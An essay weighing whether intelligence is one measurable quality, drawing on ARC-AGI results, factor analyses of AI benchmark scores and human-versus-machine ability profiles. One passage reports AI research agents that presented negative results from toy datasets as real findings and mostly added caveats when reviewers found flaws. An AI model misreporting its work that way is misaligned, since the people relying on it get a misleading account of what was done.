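Difficulty here means how far a task goes beyond what the system has practiced. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it has gained since. Suppose two systems learn a game of difficulty 6 to the same standard, and both start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge. The first needs 2 units of practice, so its score is 6 ÷ (1 + 2), or 2. The second needs 29, so its score is 6 ÷ (1 + 29), or 0.2. By this measure, the first is ten times as intelligent, although they play equally well.

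Pluralists often cite Chollet, but he isn't one of them. He wanted to compare people and machines on a measure of "human-like" general intelligence, and his formula produces a single number. That number depends on the range of tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticize him for assuming that one "space of tasks and domains" fits human experience. His argument counts against inferring a system's intelligence from its test scores, but it leaves open whether there is a general intelligence to measure.

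Chollet also designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language and very little knowledge. Two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition based on these tests. Language models scored far lower for years, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a summary by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, and then 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power.

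Chollet and his colleagues made a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition entry scored 24% on it in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters, far smaller than any chatbot, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A person who can solve such puzzles can also do many other things, but this model presumably can't. Chollet had warned against inferring general ability from success at a particular task, and his warning applies to his own test too.

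ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, and even what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, found that people could solve every game, as it reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder noted at the time that every leading AI model scored below 1%. Nine months later the scores looked like this:

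| | Standard setup | Developer's setup |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | below 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software around the model. In the standard setup, a model can remember things between moves only by writing itself notes. The developer's setup preserves the model's hidden working between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports, including one from her own outlet, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the test conditions were different. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. Her headline seems a little unfair to Astra, since the developer's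 setup mainly adds memory, and a person who had to play every move from written notes would probably do worse too.

Still, the gap in scores makes it hard to say how much intelligence a model has. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six levels of reasoning effort in both setups, and the same model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. With reasoning effort set to "none" in OpenAI's setup, it still scored 96.7%. People's scores also drop when they are tired or distracted, so psychologists test everyone under the same conditions. But a person comes with one memory, while testers must decide which memory to attach to a model before the test starts.

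ARC-AGI-3 was designed to measure efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions that successful players took on each level. In OpenAI's setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and admits that it hasn't. Astra learned faster than the typical person on a test built to distinguish learning from stored skill, which seriously weakens the idea that language models only replay skills they have stored.

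Chollet's formula might give a different result, because it also counts what players bring to the game. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and whatever part of it helps with the games belongs in the denominator, as prior knowledge or as experience. Whatever evolution and childhood have given the human players belongs there too. Nobody knows how to measure either amount, so nobody can calculate who would score higher.

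Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra as AGI, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't raise its standard in response to Astra. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. Models took about five years to do well on the first version of ARC and six months on the third.

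### A mixture with no dial

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued more directly against the single-quality view in the journal *Science* in 2024. She wrote that most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a complicated mixture of general and specialized abilities, most of them suited to a particular way of life, rather than a quantity on one scale that could be turned up or down. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of seeds every autumn and finds many of them again months later. Dogs can't do that, but they can follow a person's pointing finger. It isn't clear what it would mean to call one of these animals more intelligent than the other.

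Mitchell didn't cite a survey, and many psychologists who work on test scores believe in a general factor. The two views may be compatible, because the general factor describes how people differ, not how a mind works. Even if vision, memory and language are separate mechanisms in everyone, people's scores on them could still be correlated. Mitchell rejects the single scale, but her mixture also includes general abilities.

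Language models are a harder case for her than animals, because developers have improved many of the models' abilities at once by adding computing power. She could fairly reply that the abilities haven't improved equally, and that developers also choose what to train the models on.

### The politics of the idea

Cave traces the idea that clever people should rule back to Aristotle, who thought that people without enough reason were slaves by nature. European empires later used a similar argument to justify taking other people's land. Cave's history also covers eugenicists' use of intelligence testing. He suggests five ways this past may still influence debate about AI, but he offers them as lines of inquiry, and the evidence for them is uneven.

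Cave thinks people give intelligence too much credit. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Many people in the eighteenth century would have put hard work and thrift first, and even Galton thought ability was useless without zeal. Cave seems right, unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, in which case the scientists' statement is almost uninformative.

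Cave also argues that talk of intelligence may discourage women and African Americans from working in AI. This suggestion has the best evidence of those he makes. Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues found in 2015 that academic fields whose members prize brilliance have fewer women and African Americans. Discouraging these groups would be a good reason to talk differently, but it would not affect whether intelligence is one thing.

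Cave also suspects that the old link between intelligence and the conquest of nature encourages the hope that AI will fix climate change, which may make people less willing to cut their consumption. He quotes Hassabis's ambition to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", but has no evidence that it has led anyone to consume more. He argues that a similar association makes people worry about lawyers' jobs when automated systems do more harm to the poor. This argument was stronger in 2020, because language models can now draft contracts and write software. That gives lawyers and programmers a practical reason to worry, even if they still get more than their share of the attention.

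His fifth suggestion is that people who grew up with the idea that the clever are entitled to rule will naturally expect a superintelligent machine to rule them, and that the affluent white men at the top of the old ranking have the most to lose. This is an ingenious explanation of who is afraid, but the fear could still be justified even if people's reasons for it are bad. LeCun makes the underlying point without the history: being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things.

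Bender goes further than Cave and calls human intelligence "an ill-defined concept, based on race science". But a bad origin doesn't make an idea false. Galton worked out the idea of correlation while studying heredity, and Karl Pearson, a fellow eugenicist, gave it its usual formula. Epidemiologists and critics of IQ tests now use it routinely. Bender's history is also too simple, since neither Binet's scale nor Spearman's correlations began as race science.

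One answer to this objection is that a belief's origins matter when nothing else supports it. If Victorian gentlemen would have believed in grades of natural ability whether or not such grades existed, their belief is no evidence that the grades existed. This answer works well against Galton, who assumed his bell curve, but poorly against the positive correlations between mental tests, which anyone can check.

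Blili-Hamelin and colleagues have a better answer. They describe intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that when we call something intelligent, we both describe and judge it, as we do when we call something healthy. Defining AGI would therefore require value judgments even without Galton's influence. The history is useful because it suggests which of these judgments to examine first.

Some of the decisions are easy to miss. Most tests examine one machine working alone, although people solve many problems in groups, and Bostrom thought the fair comparison might be with the combined ability of humanity. Most definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, also count success at whatever goal a system has. By those definitions, a machine that Bostrom imagined, which tries to fill the world with as many paper clips as possible, could be extremely intelligent. It would be unintelligent if the definition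 included judging which goals are worth pursuing. A company that follows the first kind of definition will try to build machines that carry out orders, while one that includes judgment about goals might build machines that can object to them.

Intelligence can be a thick concept without being a matter of opinion. Health is a thick concept too, and doctors can still measure lung capacity and find out whether smoking reduces it. People's values help decide what goes into an index of health or intelligence, but not how anyone scores on the parts or whether someone who scores well on one part will score well on the rest.

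### AGI as a cover story

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more interested in who profits from the idea. They call AGI "a vague signifier" whose definitions mostly suit the people who offer them. Their best example is a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI that defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit, which isn't a measure of intelligence in anybody's sense. They argue that promises of AGI help executives to collect investment and public money while avoiding responsibility for present problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has said that the emissions of AI systems needn't worry anyone because AGI will solve climate change. (Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, makes a related case that belief in AGI misdirects regulation.)

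It is sensible to be suspicious of people who are selling something and to check their claims, but their motive alone doesn't show that the claims are false. Drug companies, for example, profit from medicines that work as well as from those that don't.

Hanna and Bender also made a testable claim, that chatbots are proficient only at predicting words from other words, and they treated the hope that such programs would do science on their own as part of the myth. Bender wrote in 2026 that programs for chess, translation and predicting the shapes of proteins are "all separate systems" that people built for separate purposes, and that the label "AI" creates an illusion of flexible learning. That was a fair description of the field before large language models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports state-of-the-art results from one model in software engineering, science and computer use, and 98% on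 the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. Claude didn't do this alone, but "predicting words" now describes how these models produce their output much better than it describes what they can do.

Arguments based on a particular failure have become outdated even faster. In the summer of 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called that model's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous" and presented the test as a measure of a type of intelligence that AI struggles with. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same setup that September. Marcus (2026) was more careful in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He was impressed by Astra's ability to build a working model of an unfamiliar game, but he asked how robust the ability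 was and predicted trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He may well be right, but his prediction is also about a weakness that a later model could overcome.

The arguments that last don't depend on machines being bad at anything. Chollet's distinction between having a skill and learning it efficiently applies to a perfect score as much as to a poor one. The argument about values also holds however well machines perform. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although they admitted that the models were unreliable at arithmetic and facts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues asked why arithmetic and factual accuracy should matter less than translating or writing code. The best models now have little trouble with arithmetic, but someone still has to decide which abilities are important. That decision would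 matter little if the models' abilities all rose together, because any sensible choice would then rank the models in nearly the same order.

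## Do the abilities of AI models rise together?

The abilities of AI models mostly rise together. A model that outscores its rivals on science questions usually outscores them on programming and mathematics too. The claim that intelligence is one quality depends on why this happens. Abilities would rise together if one quality produced them all, but also if developers worked on all of them at once.

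Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs to see how similarly they ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation, which considers only the order of the models, was 0.73. Two benchmarks from the same category, such as two programming tests, typically correlated at 0.79, and two from different categories at 0.68. If abilities such as programming and mathematics were unrelated, the correlation between categories should be much lower. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

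### One scale from many benchmarks

Because models so often finish in the same order, Epoch AI also gives each one a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. The main obstacle is that few models have taken the same tests. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and rests on one equation:

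score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty gets 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho's team estimated a capability of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

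A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Fitting everything together puts two models on one scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The scale's equal steps come from the choice of curve, much as Altman's came from the choice of a logarithm.

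The equation assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, and it would assign every model such a number even if the model's skills were unrelated. Ho and colleagues wrote that it is "of course not the case" that one number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, and that they used one for simplicity. The evidence that abilities rise together is how well that number predicts scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The errors differed by developer. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

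Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such patterns with principal component analysis, which doesn't require assuming there is only one. The first component accounted for about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely larger than chance would produce. It gave high weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. This combination puzzled the post's author until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five models at one end of the second component were all Claude models, and the five at the other end all came from OpenAI.

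If all 17 benchmarks correlated at exactly the median of 0.73, the first component would account for about 75% of the variance rather than half. But the two calculations used different data. For the components, Epoch AI left out benchmarks from before 2023, which probably excluded many of the weakest models, and filled in missing scores with estimates. How strongly abilities seem to rise together depends a good deal on which models are in the sample.

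### One factor, three or eight?

Other researchers have run factor analyses on their own collections of models. Ryan Burnell and colleagues did one of the earliest in 2023 and found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a single factor in a much larger sample. They preferred to call it achievement, because the benchmarks mostly measured what models had learned and gave little evidence of fluid intelligence. Aviya Maimon and colleagues reported eight factors.

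Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found the single factor in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which included some tests they wrote themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) has by far the largest sample, with models taken from a public leaderboard. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) has the most recent data, from a leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Zhu counted each reasoning setting of a model separately, which gave 421 configurations, but only 96 had scores on every benchmark.

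| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | – |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 | about 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

The shares aren't strictly comparable, because the 72% counts only variance the tests have in common. Still, they are all above the 40–60% typical of people.

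The number of factors a study finds depends partly on the researcher's rule for keeping them. One common rule keeps any factor that accounts for more variance than a single test does. A stricter method, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors in random data of the same size. In Zhu's data the second factor had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data would exceed one time in twenty, so only the first factor qualified. Maimon's team used a looser rule.

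The choice of models and tests also matters. *BenchScope* (2026) treats a benchmark's number of dimensions as relative to a particular group of models. In an extreme case, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that accounts for 95% of the variance, but the data came from ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks.

Factors too small to pass parallel analysis can still help predict a model's scores. Zhu left out one benchmark at a time and predicted the scores on it from the scores on the others. On four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools, a simple average of a model's other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. With another family of prediction methods, the average did better. An employer who knows a model's average score therefore has most of the information that the separate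 scores provide about its results on these tests.

### Has the common factor weakened?

Krakauer thinks the common factor has begun to break up. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks. These cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He then dropped the science benchmark, which didn't exist when the earliest models came out, and analyzed the other four period by period.

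| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

His explanation is that until early 2024 every laboratory used the same method, which was to build larger models and train them on more text. After that, their methods diverged. Some built models that reason at length before answering, and many gave their models tools such as web search.

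The first and last rows are weak evidence that abilities rise together. With four models and four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 60% of the variance on average even if the scores were completely unrelated, because so few data points leave little room for other patterns. With three models, it would account for about 72%. The observed figures, 64% and 79%, are only slightly higher. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small to test. In the two middle periods, no second factor passed parallel analysis.

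The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight models and then seven, which is better but still very few. He attributes it to real differences in how laboratories built their models, but it could also happen if the models became more alike in general ability. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a skill specific to that test, and that the general ability has nine times the variance of each specific skill. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.9, and the first component of four tests accounts for 92.5% of the variance. If later models differ less in general ability, so that it has only 2.7 times the variance of each skill, the correlations drop to 0.73 and the first component to 80%, although the abilities are related in the same way as before. Psychologists see the same effect when they test only university students.

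Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-benchmark scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He sees this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But his first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The more interesting results are the correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate science (0.59) and between school arithmetic and programming (0.53).

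### Age, size and shared ambitions

Children with bigger feet know more words because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Differences in release date can create similar correlations between AI benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a benchmark with results from GPT-2 in 2019 through the models of 2025 will correlate with almost anything, since models that far apart rank the same way on nearly every test.

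Removing the effect of release date weakens the common factor without eliminating it. When Krakauer did this, his first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. Zhu's first factor fell from 74.5% of the shared variance to 59.6%, though the true fall could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points.

Size has a similar effect. Kearns found that adjusting for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. He argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a stand-in for size. His own statistical model, which includes size, replaces that factor with smaller ones, and the three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. This isn't strong evidence against a general ability, because he also rescaled the scores to fit an S-shaped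 curve. With the rescaling alone, he got 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made almost no difference.

Adjustments of this kind can also remove too much. If larger and newer models do better because they have more of some general ability, subtracting the effect of size or date also subtracts that ability. Zhu makes this point about release dates, which reflect real progress as well as everything else that changed.

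Models also learn from much the same internet text. A developer who collects more of it, or cleans it better, improves the training material on chemistry, history and programming at the same time. Scores in all three would then rise together even if the model learned each subject separately.

Developers also choose which benchmarks to target. When Google announced Gemini 3 in late 2025, it compared the model with others on nineteen benchmarks. A rich company could improve all nineteen scores through nineteen separate projects, and the results would look like a general improvement. Intelligence testers have less trouble with this, because hardly anyone spends years practicing every part of an IQ test.

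### "Deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the "contingent" one, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately, and they do so because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look roughly the same either way, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories of human intelligence fit the same correlations.

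If the deep explanation is right, training on mathematics and programming should also improve a model's legal advice and its judgment about which experiments are worth running. If the contingent explanation is right, someone has to pay to improve each ability. Progress could still be broad, but it would depend on continued investment and would be slower in areas that nobody was funding.

"Claudiness" is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and this didn't also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. They have since become much better at it, but this fits both explanations, since their general ability may have grown enough to improve their mathematics, or Anthropic may have started working on it.

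Epoch AI gives more weight to the money that developers spend on specialized training. For example, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained its newest model with reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. If practice at one kind of task carried over fully to all the others, a few would be enough. But practicing many different things may be how a general ability develops, as people tend to assume about schools.

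One possible test is to find a benchmark on something so unusual that no developer has prepared for it, and see whether scores on it correlate with the general component. They should if models have an underlying general ability, but there would be no particular reason for them to if abilities rise together only because developers work on many of them at once. Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also get the most attention, so the well-known ones are a biased sample.

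Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test. They adapted three neuropsychological tests designed for people and gave them to ten models. One asks for the missing piece of a pattern (Raven's matrices), one involves searching boxes for hidden tokens, and one is a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. A model's average on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on standard benchmarks, which favors the deep world. But scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic measure of fluid intelligence in people, correlated with the standard benchmarks at only 0.09.

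Ten models are too few to measure these correlations precisely. The 0.86 could really be 0.5, and the 0.09 could be anything from about −0.6 to 0.7. The models also had trouble with pictures in general. On the box search, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from images alone and 0.99 when it also got a text description of the same boxes. Poor vision, rather than a separate ability to reason about patterns, could therefore explain the low correlation.

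### What happens when a developer removes one skill

Changing a model's training and seeing which abilities change is more informative than comparing finished models. Moonshot did something like this before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, since it planned to let anyone download the model. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, while its predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

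Pluralists can point out that Moonshot deliberately weakened its model's hacking ability, by leaving material about hacking out of the training data, while other abilities improved. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announces major advances in coding, 3D modeling and financial research. But the model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor at hacking, compared with the 57.5 points it would have gained with that material included. This suggests that most of its hacking ability came from skills also used in other work, such as programming, though ordinary programming texts probably still taught it something about security. The model may have lost knowledge more than ability, just as a good engineer who had never read about break-ins would do worse than one who had.

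Even the size of the loss depends on the scale. Removing the material canceled 17% of the gain measured in percentage points, but 27% measured on the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where points near 100% are harder to earn and count for more.

### Work that a computer can't grade

Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check, so a common factor among them provides little evidence about other kinds of work. The CRUX project gives AI agents longer and messier tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes the project's first experiment, in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention.

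*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on original research. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were reviewing for the conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

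The agents had ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The agents consulted automated reviewers over dozens of rounds of revision. These reviewers identified many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

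*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on checkable and open-ended tasks. Such a gap is plausible because reinforcement learning needs rewards, and answers that a computer can check are the easiest to reward. But the evidence from CRUX is thin. It consists of two research questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Developers have also released stronger models since then.

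A low score on research may only mean that research is harder, so it doesn't show that research is a separate ability. By Ho and colleagues' equation, a model with a capability of 2.65 gets 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and 12% on one with a difficulty of 3.3, if both have a slope of 3. The model's capability is the same in both cases, and only the difficulty differs. The case for a separate ability would be much stronger if many models attempted open-ended research and the best at checkable tasks often weren't the best at research. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with newer models, which could eventually provide enough results to compare how models rank on the two kinds of task.

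## Can people and machines be measured on one scale?

A single score can predict the results of AI models fairly well but still be a poor way to compare them with people. Models that program well are usually good at mathematics too, but a model that programs better than most engineers may still be worse than they are at remembering last week's meeting. Supporters of the ability-profile view therefore compare people and machines one ability at a time and treat any total score as a convenient summary.

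The best argument for this view is that a total discards information that people need. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose levels in four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the task needs level 4 in the second ability and the system has only level 2. Someone who saw only the totals, 9 for the system and 5 for the task, would expect it to succeed.

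People who believe intelligence is a single quality also have little reason to object to profiles. If one quality does lie behind all the abilities, the profiles will show them rising and falling together. But each entry in a profile raises the original problem on a smaller scale. Saying that a model has more mathematical ability than a person assumes that "mathematical ability" is the same thing in both.

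### One task, many interfaces

The Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues call the project of measuring the mental abilities of people, animals and machines in a common way "universal psychometrics". Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, argue that the task should stay exactly the same while the interface changes to suit whoever is taking the test. They mention Kate Allatt, who once had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realized she could spell out words by blinking. A test that required speech would not have measured her mental abilities, because she couldn't control the muscles needed to talk.

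They say a fair interface can't add information about the task or hide any. An early trial showed that this rule is hard to follow. People and some simple learning programs did the same exercises through different interfaces, and the people didn't clearly do better. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly. They had good reasons, since the patterns were simple and nothing in the test involved other people. But they also seem to have judged the test partly by who won, and a test that counts as valid only when people win could never show that a machine was better.

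### Rating what tasks demand

Hernández-Orallo later worked with Zhou and colleagues on a method called ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), which starts with the tasks. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover kinds of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person. In a well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while she is away. Working out where Sally will look might rate level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with numbers.

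OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people had also rated, its ratings correlated with their agreed ratings at 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the rubric. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One of Meta's Llama models had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and averaged 62% on the questions that mainly tested it. If testers added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

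The result also doesn't depend on which other models take the test, as the result of a factor analysis does. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis misses any ability that nearly all the models have or lack. That makes it a poor guide to what people and machines have in common.

The 15 profiles differed in their pattern of strengths as well as their overall level. Bigger models mainly knew more, while models that reason at length before answering did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds. The ratings also help to predict success on unfamiliar tasks. When a question that a model got right was paired with one it got wrong, predictions based on the ratings gave the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

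But these profiles are all of language models. To compare them with people, researchers would need to give people the same questions and check whether the rated demands also predict people's mistakes.

Another proposal is to evaluate "generality" instead of intelligence. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines generality as a model's average performance over the tasks it might face. Measuring this doesn't require assuming that any quality inside the model produces the performance, but someone still has to choose how much each task counts, as with Legg and Hutter's score.

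They also offer a formula by which a system is more general if its successes are less spread over levels of difficulty. By this formula, a system that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond is about 32 times as general as one that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 10. Yet the second system can do everything the first can and more, so its average is higher. The two definitions can therefore rank the same systems in opposite orders.

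In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) describe intelligence as "a multidimensional space of competencies". The profiles they propose would include traits that ordinary benchmarks miss, such as whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. An employer might care more about these traits than about a few extra points in mathematics, though the traits are hardly amounts of intelligence.

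### The same test can measure different things

Psychologists who compare groups of people, such as speakers of two languages, first check for measurement invariance. A test has it if people with the same level of the quality being tested can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. In a simple version,

expected score = starting level + loading × ability

where the loading is the number of points that each extra unit of ability adds. If the loading differs between groups, a ten-point gap doesn't mean the same thing in both. If the starting level differs, one can compare people within each group but can't compare a member of one group with a member of the other.

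A test item from *A Definition of AGI* shows how this can go wrong with machines. The test-taker sees the list "Fleep, Zorp, Glim, Chair" and has to state the nonsense words in alphabetical order. Psychologists use items like this to test working memory, because a person who can no longer see the list has to hold the words in mind while sorting them. A language model still has the list in its input while it answers, like a person who can keep looking at the page, so the item mostly tests whether it can tell nonsense words from real ones and put them in order.

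Suppose people's expected score on ten such items is 2 plus their memory level, which runs from 0 to 8, while a model scores 10 whatever its memory is like. A person and a model who both score 10 look equal, but only the person's score is evidence of an excellent memory.

If a model's job is to sort lists, its success at sorting the words is good evidence that it will do the job well. But psychologists usually use these items because people who do well on them tend to be good at other things, such as following long spoken instructions. This inference may fail for a model that got the answer another way. Zhou and colleagues left working memory and processing speed out of their scales because they think we can learn little about AI from these categories. They kept reasoning and comprehension, which they think do apply to AI.

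### Ten human abilities, scored for machines

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to measure machines against a list of human abilities. It scores them out of ten in each of ten areas.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
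| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's profile is extremely uneven. It got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, because it couldn't recall what a user had told it the day before. People can have severe amnesia and still do mathematics, but psychologists would treat such an uneven profile as the result of an injury.

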